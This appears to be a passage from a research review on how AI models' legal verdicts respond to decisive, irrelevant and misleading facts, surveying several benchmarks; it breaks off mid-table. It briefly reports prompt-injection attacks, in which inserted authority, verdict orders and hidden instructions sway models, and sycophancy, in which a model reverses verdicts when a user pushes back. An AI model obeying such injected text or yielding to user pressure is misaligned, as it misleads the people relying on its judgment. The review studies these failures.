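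The suite also tests changes that should not affect the answer. The main results here come from attacks, in which the researchers added text such as an invented authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 kept the same list of articles less than 6% of the time. However, adding or dropping a single article counts as a change, and the published rates imply that only about 2% of its lists were entirely correct before the attack. Many of these lists would probably have varied without any attack, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary neutral edits.

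### Which edits do models miss?

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test for guilty verdicts, with 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the original facts establish a named charge, and a change to one legal condition defeats it. A language model wrote the edited cases. Two criminal-law students then independently reviewed each of the 12,564 candidates, and a law professor settled the 1,492 on which they disagreed. The review was not blind, since the reviewers knew which answer each edit was meant to produce, but most such tests receive much less legal review.

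The paper tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model with 8 billion parameters, which gave its verdict without writing any reasoning first. The model convicted in both versions of 624 of the 1,147 pairs used for diagnosis (54%), so its correct-flip rate on these pairs was at most 46%. The paper gives the number of failures for each kind of edit but not the total number of pairs, which can be estimated from each kind's share of the whole data set.

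| What the edit changes | Example | Pairs with a conviction both times |
|---|---|---|
| An element of the offence | The accused did not know that the goods were stolen | 153 of about 409 (37%) |
| Personal responsibility | The accused was too young to be criminally responsible | 286 of about 533 (54%) |
| Justification | The accused was stopping an attack in progress | 185 of about 204 (91%) |

A plausible explanation for the last row is that self-defence leaves the usual facts of the crime in place. The accused still struck the victim, meant to do it and caused an injury. A model that only matches these facts to the charge will convict, because acquitting requires also asking whether the act was justified. An edit that removes an element of the crime takes away one of the usual facts, so the match is weaker. Lawyers might dispute some of these acquittals, because justifications have their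 own conditions, such as the absence of an obviously less harmful way to avoid a danger, but they are very unlikely to dispute nine in ten.

Chen and colleagues' results neither confirm nor contradict this ranking. They break down scores by kind of edit only for LexGuard, whose lowest overall score was on edits to mental state and role in the offence. About seven of the 24 pairs in that category were decisive.

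A decisive fact can also be missing from the text. Wang and colleagues took 70 cases from another collection and wrote two versions of each that did not establish the charge. One left out a necessary fact, and the other said only that the defendant was accused of being involved in the named crime. Qwen3-8B-Base found the charge established in 85% of these 140 texts. It must therefore have convicted on the bare accusation in at least 49 of 70 cases, even if it was wrong about every text that left out a necessary fact. The model seems to have a strong default towards guilt, since it cannot have overlooked an exculpatory fact in texts that contained only an accusation.

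Other models have different defaults, and the prompt can change them. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tried several prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B on Chinese cases, some of which had been rewritten to make the accused innocent. With a plain prompt, the model convicted 29.64% of the innocent and the same share of the guilty, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. A second prompt asked it to extract the key facts, then consider the offence, any justification and personal responsibility in turn. With this prompt, it convicted 96.07% of the guilty and 53.21% of the innocent. The second prompt thus led the model to convict more innocent people, but it also made the verdicts respond to whether the accused was guilty.

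Edited cases may also contain accidental signs of innocence that real cases lack. Jeong and Lee trained a model on edited innocent cases and tested it on 3,412 real judgments from South Korea, where it convicted in 82.93% of the innocent cases among them. They attribute this to artificial cues in the training cases. The change of country could also have contributed, as could the fact that real judgments often follow the prosecution's account of events even when the court acquits.

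Wang and colleagues have better evidence for the same suspicion because they stayed within Chinese law. After training on their pairs, Qwen3-8B-Base decided new pairs almost perfectly, but it found the charge established in more than 94% of the texts with insufficient or no evidence, which is worse than before training. A high score on edited cases is therefore more convincing if the model also does well on cases produced in a different way.

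### Noticing the fact, choosing the rule and applying it

When a model convicts despite self-defence, the verdict alone does not show whether the model overlooked the attack, failed to consider the rule on self-defence, or misapplied it. Zhang and colleagues' trade-secret problems help to separate these failures, because the models receive both the facts and the rules.

In the worked example, a company sues a former employee for taking its secrets. The employee cites a precedent in which another company lost because it had no security measures. The company suing now had none either and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. The first task is to list the differences that could make the precedent a poor guide. Here the only one is the employee's knowledge, because the waiver favours the employee, whose side won in the precedent. The second task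 is to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference and whether the opponent could play it down. The third is to list every difference that can be emphasised and cannot be played down.

These are the percentages of correct answers for the models, all from 2025:

| Model | List the differences | Assess one difference | Find all that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
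| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100 | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.82 | 11.46 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100 | 30.04 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores in the first column show that the models could identify a difference when the facts of each case were given as four labels, but not that a model would identify the same fact in a story. A lawyer who reads that the drawings lay on the reception desk has to recognise this as a lack of security measures, and Zhang and colleagues had already done that step for the models.

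Part of the fall in the last column comes from the strict marking, which accepts only a complete and exact list. If GPT-5 assessed each difference with 92.09% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all of four differences right 72% of the time and all of eight right 52% of the time. Eight is the most that two cases with four facts each could require. GPT-5 scored 23.32%, so small independent errors do not seem to explain the whole drop. For Qwen3 with reasoning, the same calculation for four differences gives 38%, close to its actual 33.99%.

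Zhang and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind some answers. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b correctly listed the four differences but called one of them significant on the grounds that nothing in the precedent served the same purpose. The precedent did include another fact, the defendant's use of invasive techniques, that supported the same legal issue. The model had the necessary information and the rule but failed to connect them.

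Longer reasoning did not reliably prevent such errors. When assessing one difference, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) on problems it got wrong and 3,081 on those it got right. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Harder problems probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison does not show that longer reasoning does harm. Results from the two versions of Qwen3 suggest that reasoning helps a great deal, since accuracy on the second task was 78.66% with reasoning and 30.04% without it.

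The real cases that Chen and colleagues used provide some evidence on how much error comes from choosing the wrong rule. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict sentences, first on its own and then with the correct articles of law supplied. Its root-mean-square error fell from 14.5 months to 13.9 on one collection and from 28.5 to 23.9 on another. If choosing the wrong articles had been the main cause of error, supplying the right ones should have reduced it more. But judges have discretion over sentences, so even a model that applied the law perfectly would make some errors.

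Wang and colleagues tried to locate the failure inside Qwen3-8B-Base. They took pairs of cases that the model had decided correctly and measured how its internal state differed between the guilty and innocent versions. They then used those differences to adjust its internal state on innocent cases where it had wrongly convicted. With a strong enough adjustment, the model acquitted in roughly 71% to 83% of these cases.

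The same adjustments also weakened the model's correct convictions in the matching guilty cases. Differences learned from edits to personal responsibility, such as the accused's age or sanity, pushed self-defence cases towards acquittal too. The adjustments may therefore push verdicts towards acquittal in general, whether or not the model noticed the attack, so their effect doesn't show that the model registered this decisive fact but failed to use it.

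### Do newer models take account of the circumstances?

The models in these tests are small or have newer successors. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6. The study did not edit any facts, so its results are only indirect evidence about whether a verdict depends on a particular fact.

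They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them for the evaluation. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One followed the court's actual decision. A "rigid" judgment applied the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one relied on legal grounds that the record did not support. The researchers then compared the model's outcome, including the length of any sentence, with all three and assigned it to the nearest. A model misses when its outcome is closer to the rigid or ungrounded judgment than to the court's. They summarise the direction of the misses in one number:

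signed share = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) ÷ all misses

Claude Sonnet 5 missed in 20 of the 128 cases. Fifteen of those misses were rigid and 5 were ungrounded, for a signed share of 0.5. GPT-5.6 missed in only 8 cases, 7 of them rigid. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 7 rigid misses and 5 ungrounded ones, too few to establish a direction. Across these three models and Grok 4.6, 39 of 53 misses were rigid. The three open-weight models in the comparison had mostly ungrounded misses, including 39 of Qwen3.8-27B's 58.

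We would expect a rigid miss if the circumstances that moved the court had too little effect on the model. But Tu and colleagues classify outcomes and do not score the arguments for them. A model could weigh a defendant's circumstances carefully, still settle on the statute's default sentence, and be counted as rigid, while another could reach the court's sentence for a bad reason and be counted as correct. One could test directly whether the circumstances affect the model's sentence by deleting a mitigating one from each case and checking whether the sentence rises.

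## Does the verdict hold when only irrelevant details change?

A model that responds to every decisive fact can still judge cases badly if it also responds to facts that the law ignores. Models tend to handle details unrelated to the law well, such as the weather on the day of the crime. They do much worse with details that look legally important but aren't, such as property that belongs to somebody else or a bystander's opinion of the charge.

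Many of the tests compare a model's accuracy before and after a change instead of counting how many answers changed. Comparing accuracy can hide instability. If a model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, its accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed.

### Adding facts that change nothing

American bankruptcy law has exemptions that let people who cannot pay their debts keep some of their property. Each exemption covers one kind of property up to a limit, such as $4,450 of a car's value. States have different lists of exemptions, and which one applies depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. Several possessions may share the same exemption limit, so finding the plan that protects the most can be hard even for lawyers.

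In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates such problems. It draws on more than 500 possessions, each labelled with the exemptions that apply to it. It puts them into sentence templates that a legal professional had screened and calculates the correct answer. The program can then add a sentence that doesn't change the answer, so no lawyer has to work out the answer to the new version.

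In one problem, Megha and Dalia Joshi have moved from Arizona to Wisconsin. The program adds that Megha spent 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which does not change her legal home. It also adds an $8,150 savings account in the debtor's name that belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. Unlike with the red door in Dana's story, a lawyer has to apply a rule to see that these details are irrelevant. Ignoring the account without asking who owned it would be careless. The test therefore measures legal skill as well as resistance to distraction.

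The team tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, on five tasks. In the hardest task, the model must write a complete plan stating how much of each possession each exemption protects. The table shows F1 scores on that task, with 100 problems per condition. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer includes something wrong or omits something right. The opinions are unsupported remarks about the property or the exemptions, with no legal force.

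| Model | Nothing added | Irrelevant facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.876 | 0.148 | 0.765 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.870 | 0.639 | 0.758 | 0.701 |
| GPT-5 | 0.844 | 0.529 | 0.742 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.507 | 0.742 | 0.291 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.817 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.582 |
| o4-mini | 0.734 | 0.400 | 0.621 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.347 |
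| GPT-4.1 | 0.601 | 0.462 | 0.246 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |

F1 probably makes these drops look smaller than they are. Every score in the table equals 2a ÷ (1 + a) for some whole percentage a, which suggests that a is the share of plans the model got right. If so, the irrelevant facts reduced GPT-5's share of correct plans from 73% to 36%, and o3's from 78% to 8%.

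The same added facts lowered scores much less when the question was only how much property the creditors could take. GPT-5's score fell from 0.862 to 0.850 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.865 to 0.837, though o3's dropped further, from 0.868 to 0.764. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can discount irrelevant material in a simple task but have trouble doing so in a complex one.

The form of the answer may also contribute. If a model wrongly treats the nephew's account as the couple's property, but an unused allowance covers it, the total left for creditors would still be correct, while the plan would contain a claim to property that the couple don't own. A longer list of possessions is a less likely explanation, at least for GPT-5, whose score on the planning task fell by only 0.034 in a separate test when the number of genuine possessions rose from two to eight.

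Opinions had a less consistent effect. They lowered GPT-4.1's score more than irrelevant facts did, but lowered o3's far less. When the task was to match each possession to its exemptions, opinions lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.755 to 0.533, but the scores of GPT-5 and o3 rose slightly.

The study has no paraphrase baseline. It also samples each problem independently, so it appears to compare similar groups of problems rather than the same problems with and without the additions. Both limitations make small score changes hard to interpret. When the task was only to find which exemption laws applied, all six reasoning models scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher with irrelevant facts. The paper suggests that extra information may encourage more careful analysis, but a slightly easier batch of problems would produce the same pattern. Neither sampling nor wording plausibly explains a fall as large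 as o3's on the planning task.

### Filler, typing errors and clients without lawyers

People who describe their own legal problems include many irrelevant facts. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's performance, because a lawyer has already removed the irrelevant facts and put the rest in order. They cite estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

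To illustrate the gap, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law-school exam questions, and gave them to three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. In one version, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In another, they put two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. They also added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word.

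Accuracy generally fell, but the same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. The ranking of the three models changed in each of the three experiments. Adding more typing errors did not always lower accuracy.

The experiment has only 100 questions, so a few different answers can reorder models with similar scores. It also has no baseline for how much ordinary rewording changes the answers. The padded versions lost all their line breaks, so the missing layout may have caused some of the errors. Lou and Shin present the results as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions. They predict that irrelevant details closer to the subject of the question would cause more errors than scenery. The results from bankruptcy law are consistent with this, though the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

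### Changing who the defendant is

Real judgments contain many details that should not affect the outcome, and a tester can change them one at a time. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on Trial* with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 attributes, including the defendant's sex, education and wealth, the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online.

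For each attribute, the researchers found the words in the judgment that stated it and replaced them with an alternative. For example, they changed a male defendant to female and kept the rest of the case the same. Chinese judgments don't normally record some of the attributes, such as sexual orientation, so the researchers added them. This produced 177,100 versions. They gave the model each version in a separate query and told it to act as a judge and pass sentence.

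The paper measures inconsistency as the share of judgments in which the model's answer differs when the attribute changes, averaged over all attributes, with more weight on those that have more cases. With the temperature at zero, the average across 15 models was over 15%, though the paper also gives it as around 18%. The answers are mostly prison terms in months, so this is not a rate of wrongful convictions, and a change from 36 months to 37 presumably counts as much as a change from 36 to 72.

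The figure also includes the kind of instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found with identical prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability, but their measure of inconsistency does not subtract it.

Their test for bias deals with random variation better. It asks whether one value of an attribute leads to longer sentences on average, using a regression that can be written as follows:

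ln(months in prison + 1) = effect of the attribute + usual level for that judgment + random error

Because each judgment has its own usual level, the regression in effect compares different versions of the same case. Random variation lengthens some sentences and shortens others, so over many cases it should largely cancel out. The researchers tested 96 attribute values, and at a 10% threshold about ten of them would appear significant by chance alone. They therefore calculated how likely it was that chance would produce as many significant results as they found. By this standard, 14 of the 15 models were biased. (The calculation treats the 96 results as independent, which is doubtful because they come from the same judgments.)

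Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the models less consistent but reduced the number of attributes with a significant effect. We would expect this if random variation were hiding real biases. However, a replacement phrase that is awkward in every case could also shift every sentence in the same direction. A paraphrase baseline would help rule this out.

The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer sentences. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions, so the models may have learned them from court records. But court records are probably not the only source, because sexual orientation also had an effect in some models and Chinese judgments rarely mention it.

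Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning, although the DeepSeek reasoning model did not do significantly better. None was good at sentencing, and on average their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months.

### When is an attribute legally relevant?

Some of the 65 attributes matter in certain cases. A defendant's occupation should not normally affect the sentence, but it can be part of the offence of accepting bribes. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded such cases when they varied occupation, and made similar exclusions for other attributes. The time of the crime, another of the attributes, is usually irrelevant but would be decisive in Dana's case.

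Other attributes have no legal weight but can help predict the sentence. The level of the court and the type of pretrial restriction placed on the defendant were among the attributes that most often affected the models' sentences. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model trained on real judgments could learn to associate them with longer sentences. Using the court's level would be sensible if the model had to predict a sentence from few details of the case.

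The models in this study were instead given the facts of the case and told to decide it as a judge, and a judge should not add months to a sentence because of the building where the trial is held. A change in sentence after a change of court is therefore an error here, even though associating courts with sentences could help a model predict real sentences. This may help explain why the models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to show more bias.

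### Misleading law and other people's opinions

An earlier study also led by Yiran Hu comes closer to measuring the effect of ordinary changes in wording. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four similar charges applied. It then interfered with each step of a syllogism: the major premise (the legal rule), the minor premise (the facts), and the conclusion reached by applying the rule to the facts.

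The five models, all now old, are GPT-3.5, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Chinese, Baichuan2 7B, ChatGLM3 6B and Farui, a legal model from Alibaba's cloud business. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model lost on the main set of 3,323 cases. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 60% would have a loss of 25%. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Change | Step | Smallest and largest loss |
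|---|---|---|
| Common synonym for an ordinary word | Facts | −1.3% to 0.2% |
| Remark about good or stormy weather | Facts | −1.9% to 0.5% |
| Legal synonyms for legally important words | Facts | 5.4% to 9.7% |
| Legal elements of a similar offence added | Facts | 11.2% to 36.7% |
| Statute on a similar offence supplied | Rule | 2.9% to 30.6% |
| Similar offence named in the question | Rule | 10.7% to 27.0% |
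| Earlier offence by the same person | Conclusion | 1.6% to 36.4% |
| School pupil's opinion, naming a wrong charge | Conclusion | 8.5% to 37.7% |
| Lawyer's or judge's opinion, naming a wrong charge | Conclusion | 19.3% to 44.2% |

The remark about good weather is a useful baseline because it is about as long as the pupil's opinion. GPT-3.5 lost 0.3% of its accuracy after the weather remark and 18.5% after the opinion, so length can't explain the difference. Accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change, but the comparison still makes ordinary noise an unlikely explanation for the larger losses.

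Even a child's opinion about a criminal charge lowered the models' accuracy. The models may have treated any mention of a charge as a hint about the answer. Status also mattered, because all five models lost more accuracy when the opinion came from a lawyer or judge. Farui, the legal model, was the most accurate of the five before any change and was generally less affected by interference, but its accuracy loss still reached 34.6% when the opinion came from a legal professional. The opinion did the most damage at the beginning or end of the prompt.

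Some of these edits may not be neutral. If a tester adds the legal elements of arson to a case about an industrial accident, the new text may supply an intention that the original facts lacked, and arson might then be the right answer. Hu and colleagues had legal experts prepare the additions and meant to leave the legal facts unchanged, but the losses in that row are still weaker evidence of error than those caused by a pupil's opinion, which has no bearing on the charge.

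Telling the models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime did little to help. The loss caused by the added legal elements rose from 31.3% to 33.4% for Baichuan2 and fell from 12.3% to 10.7% for ChatGLM3. GPT-5.2's poor results under Chen and colleagues' attacks suggest that newer models can also be vulnerable to misleading legal material, but its unstable answers make those results hard to interpret.

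### Expert cues and framing in newer models

*AFL-Law*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested newer models on 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. The models were GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok 4. Each model first decided each case from a neutral presentation. The test then added an expert cue favouring one side, framed the case to favour one side, or translated it from English into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish.

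The expert cue changed 37% of verdicts for the model listed as Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4. Framing had a larger effect, changing the verdict in 71% of cases for GPT-5.4 at the lower reasoning effort, 76% at the higher effort, and 100% for Grok 4-20-R.

The rate of 100% probably means that each case was framed once for each side and counted as changed if either framing reversed the verdict. Otherwise, framings that supported the model's original verdict should have kept the rate lower. A model that always sided with the framing would score 100% on this measure, because one of the two framings must oppose the verdict it gave on the neutral version. A reversal is an error if the framing only used warmer language about one party, but not necessarily if it left out facts that helped the other party, because the model was then deciding a different case.

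The rise from 71% to 76% is five cases in 100, which is too few to show that more reasoning makes a model easier to sway. The result still suggests that more reasoning did not solve the problem.

*AFL-Law* does not compare its headline figures with a baseline for how often verdicts change when a case is paraphrased or the same prompt is run again. Translation is a rough substitute, since it changes the wording but keeps the facts. Verdicts were more stable under translation than under the expert cue or the framing, so wording alone probably did not cause most of the flips. More reasoning improved stability in Chinese and Spanish but not in Hindi.

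*FramingQA* (2026) gives a reason to use a better baseline. It tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on law, medicine and finance questions, which they answered without writing any reasoning first. Models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency, and their answers changed between two wordings of the same framing as well as between different framings.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports five experiments with 13 models, which responded to both the text of a rule and its purpose. This held across differently worded scenarios, system prompts and response scales. The two findings are compatible, because a model's average response can follow the rule even if many of its individual answers depend on wording. Someone who asks about a single case could still get one of those answers.

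### Opposing arguments and legitimate changes of mind

A judge is supposed to consider an advocate's argument even if it adds no new facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that the right to be heard requires some possibility of persuading the judge. So a model that changes its verdict after a new argument has not automatically made an error, especially in a hard case. But a judge who always agrees with the better advocate is not exercising independent judgment.

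The study used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each judge received the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

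Some of this influence was probably legitimate, since legal content seems to affect who wins. In a further test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The test doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from style.

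The order of the arguments has no legal significance, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the model acting as judge. They compared this with how often each model gave its most common verdict when it received no arguments. They concluded that, in almost all cases, order had a substantially greater effect than ordinary instability.

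The comparison is not clear-cut, because how often two runs disagree depends on how the model's inconsistency is spread across cases. If a model gives its most common verdict in 92% of runs on average, two runs should disagree about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) if it is equally consistent in every case. The figure is 8% if it always gives the same verdict in most cases and splits evenly between two verdicts in the rest. The last column below applies this calculation to the published figures.

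| Judge | Verdict changed when order was reversed | Expected disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 8% to 15% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 13.8% | 11% to 20% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning effort | 17.2% | 7% to 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 3% to 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 12% to 21% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 29% to 41% |
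| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning effort | 57.8% | 28% to 40% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversing the order of the arguments seems to have had no more effect than asking again. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed the verdict at least three times as often as repetition would. Both comparisons are rough because the repetition rates come from runs without arguments, and two good opposing arguments could make a model's verdict less stable. A better baseline would repeat the same prompt, including the arguments.

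GPT-5 nano's result is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. In the main experiment, it had looked like one of the most independent judges because even the strongest advocate gained little advantage with it, but it probably could not tell good arguments from bad ones.

Suttle and Lillis support this interpretation with a one-sided test. They first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then again with only an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%, which is no higher than we would expect from asking Gemini the same question twice. A model can thus be insensitive to advocates because it has a settled view of the case or because it cannot compare arguments, and a tester must vary something else to distinguish the two.

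The one-sided test also had a second version, in which the argument came as a reply to the model's own earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, changed its verdict 11% of the time when the argument came with the facts alone, but 55% of the time when it came as a reply. The other Claude set-ups showed similar gaps, while GPT-5.1 changed its verdict somewhat less often in the second version. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. The legal argument was equally legitimate in both versions, so the 44-point difference came from the form of the conversation, which has no legal weight.

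## Does the written analysis change with the verdict?

Most tests that edit a legal case score only the verdict, so they cannot show whether the reasons also changed. The few studies that examine the written analysis suggest that models change their analysis more readily than their verdict. When the question is changed to ask about a different article of a human rights treaty, a model nearly always names the new article but adjusts its verdict less reliably. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the samples are small, the models are well behind the best of 2026, and the verdict should have stayed the same in many of the cases.

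### Do the factors a model credits follow the facts?

In some areas of law, judges weigh factors instead of applying a short list of elements like the one for burglary. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) describes factors as considerations that a decision maker must or may take into account, and gives spousal support as an example. Factors can come from a statute or from the courts. A written analysis of such a case attributes the result to certain factors, so a tester can change the facts behind one factor and see whether the model's analysis still attributes the result to it.

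Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula did this in FACET, a 2026 working paper on US tort law (compensation for wrongful harm). Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, report that the models in FACET updated their accounts for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. Their one-sentence summary gives no figures and names no models, so the finding is better treated as a lead than as a measured result.

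"Canonical" presumably refers to how standard a factor is in legal writing. Suppose a customer slips on a spill that has been on a shop floor for an hour. Any textbook account of negligence covers whether the shop took reasonable care, but fewer cover whether it kept to its own cleaning schedule. Now suppose instead that the spill happened seconds before the fall and the shop had kept to its schedule. If the FACET finding holds, the model's analysis would drop the point about the schedule but still fault the shop for a lack of care. The model may have been trained on so many discussions of reasonable care that it can produce that sentence without using the facts. This would be a problem for lawyers, because the reasons that look most authoritative would be the least connected to the case.

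An analysis can also look unchanged when it has correctly reversed its finding on care. A competent analysis of negligence discusses reasonable care whether or not the shop took it, so a tester who records only which factors the model treats as important could miss the reversal. It would be safer to also record which side each factor favours.

### Swapping the law while the facts stay fixed

In their own experiment, Sadhu and colleagues changed the authority and kept the facts the same. They used four collections of legal texts, and "authority" means something different in each.

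| Data set | What the model reads | What the researchers change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights | The question asks about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) instead of Article 8 (private and family life) | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| SCOTUS | The first 6,000 characters of a US Supreme Court opinion | The question asks whether the opinion is about economic activity instead of criminal procedure | 30.0% to 76.7% |
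| ContractNLI | A non-disclosure agreement | The question asks about a ban on solicitation instead of notice of compelled disclosure | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | An excerpt that cites a precedent, with five possible holdings (statements of what the precedent decided) | The precedent's name becomes "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

In one illustration of the ECHR test, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A typical model would find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

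The seven open-weight models were Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and the legal model Legal-Δ 14B. Llama 3.3 70B was run only on the ECHR and SCOTUS tests. Each model was prompted to reason step by step, name the legal test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Each test used 30 cases per model.

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the test. Among the four combinations of moving and staying that are possible after an edit, the common failure would therefore be an analysis that moves, at least in name, while the verdict stays. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a named authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. (They also found that models often obeyed an instruction hidden among the facts of a case, which is a security weakness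 rather than evidence about their reasons.)

The naming rate was high because the prompt required an authority and the question already contained one. The researchers searched the text for the authority's name, so a model could satisfy the measure by repeating the question, and the models usually did so in their first sentence. As the researchers say, this kind of naming is poor evidence of anything. We can also learn little from it about how models behave when they choose for themselves which statute or precedent to cite.

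### How often should the verdict have changed?

A model that understood the law perfectly would not always change its verdict, because a prisoner's treatment may violate both articles or neither, and the verdict should then be the same for both questions. So a naming rate near 100% and a flip rate near 45% don't show that the authority had no effect in more than half of the cases.

Each sample had 15 positive and 15 negative cases. Suppose that 15 of the ECHR cases are violations of Article 8 and that none of the 30 involves a violation of Article 3. A model that gets everything right would change its verdict in 50% of those 30 cases. The published range of 31.0% to 58.6% includes 50%, so we can't tell from the range alone whether the models did badly.

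For ContractNLI, Sadhu and colleagues checked the original labels and found that the correct answers to the two questions differed in 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its answer in 40% of cases. All six models tested on ContractNLI changed theirs more often than that. On the 12 agreements where the answer should change, they changed it between 50.0% and 66.7% of the time, so each model must also have changed its answer on some of the 18 agreements where it should have stayed the same.

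| Model | Changed when it should | Changed when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ 14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |

These counts are derived from the published percentages, and some rows total fewer than 30 because a model did not always give a usable verdict. Overall, the models changed their answer in 64% of the cases where they should have and 34% of the cases where they should not have. Most of them were therefore responding to the obligation in the question, though they missed a third or more of the required changes and made others that the contract did not justify. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about equally often in both kinds of case, but the samples were only 10 and 15 cases, so this could easily be chance.

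The researchers also chose ECHR and SCOTUS cases in which the correct verdict always differs between the two questions, and gave them to the five general-purpose models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, and choosing each verdict by coin toss would change it 50% of the time. These models changed theirs in 21.4% to 53.3% of the ECHR cases and 33.3% to 66.7% of the SCOTUS cases. A model that gives the same verdict twice must be wrong once, so these rates are also upper limits on pair accuracy. They don't depend on the naming rate.

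This result is still about verdicts. A model that considered Article 3 carefully but set the threshold for inhuman treatment too low would find a violation of both articles, and its analysis could still be faithful. To distinguish this mistake from a failure to use Article 3, someone would have to read what the models wrote about the prisoner's treatment, because the study's automatic measures only detect the article's name.

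Unlike an edit to Dana's story, swapping the article also changes the legal question. Moving from Article 8 to Article 3 is like asking whether Dana committed burglary and then whether she committed arson. If the model convicts her of one and acquits her of the other, it has answered two different questions, and we learn little about which sentence in either analysis affected the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully remove this problem. Changing what a rule says while keeping its name would avoid it.

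### Rewording and an authority that does not exist

To find out how much of the change came from wording alone, the researchers reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning. They also replaced Article 3 with a placeholder that has no legal standing. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed in these tests and in the two versions of the article swap.

| Model | Question reworded | Placeholder article | Article 3, balanced cases | Article 3, verdict should change |
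|---|---|---|---|---|
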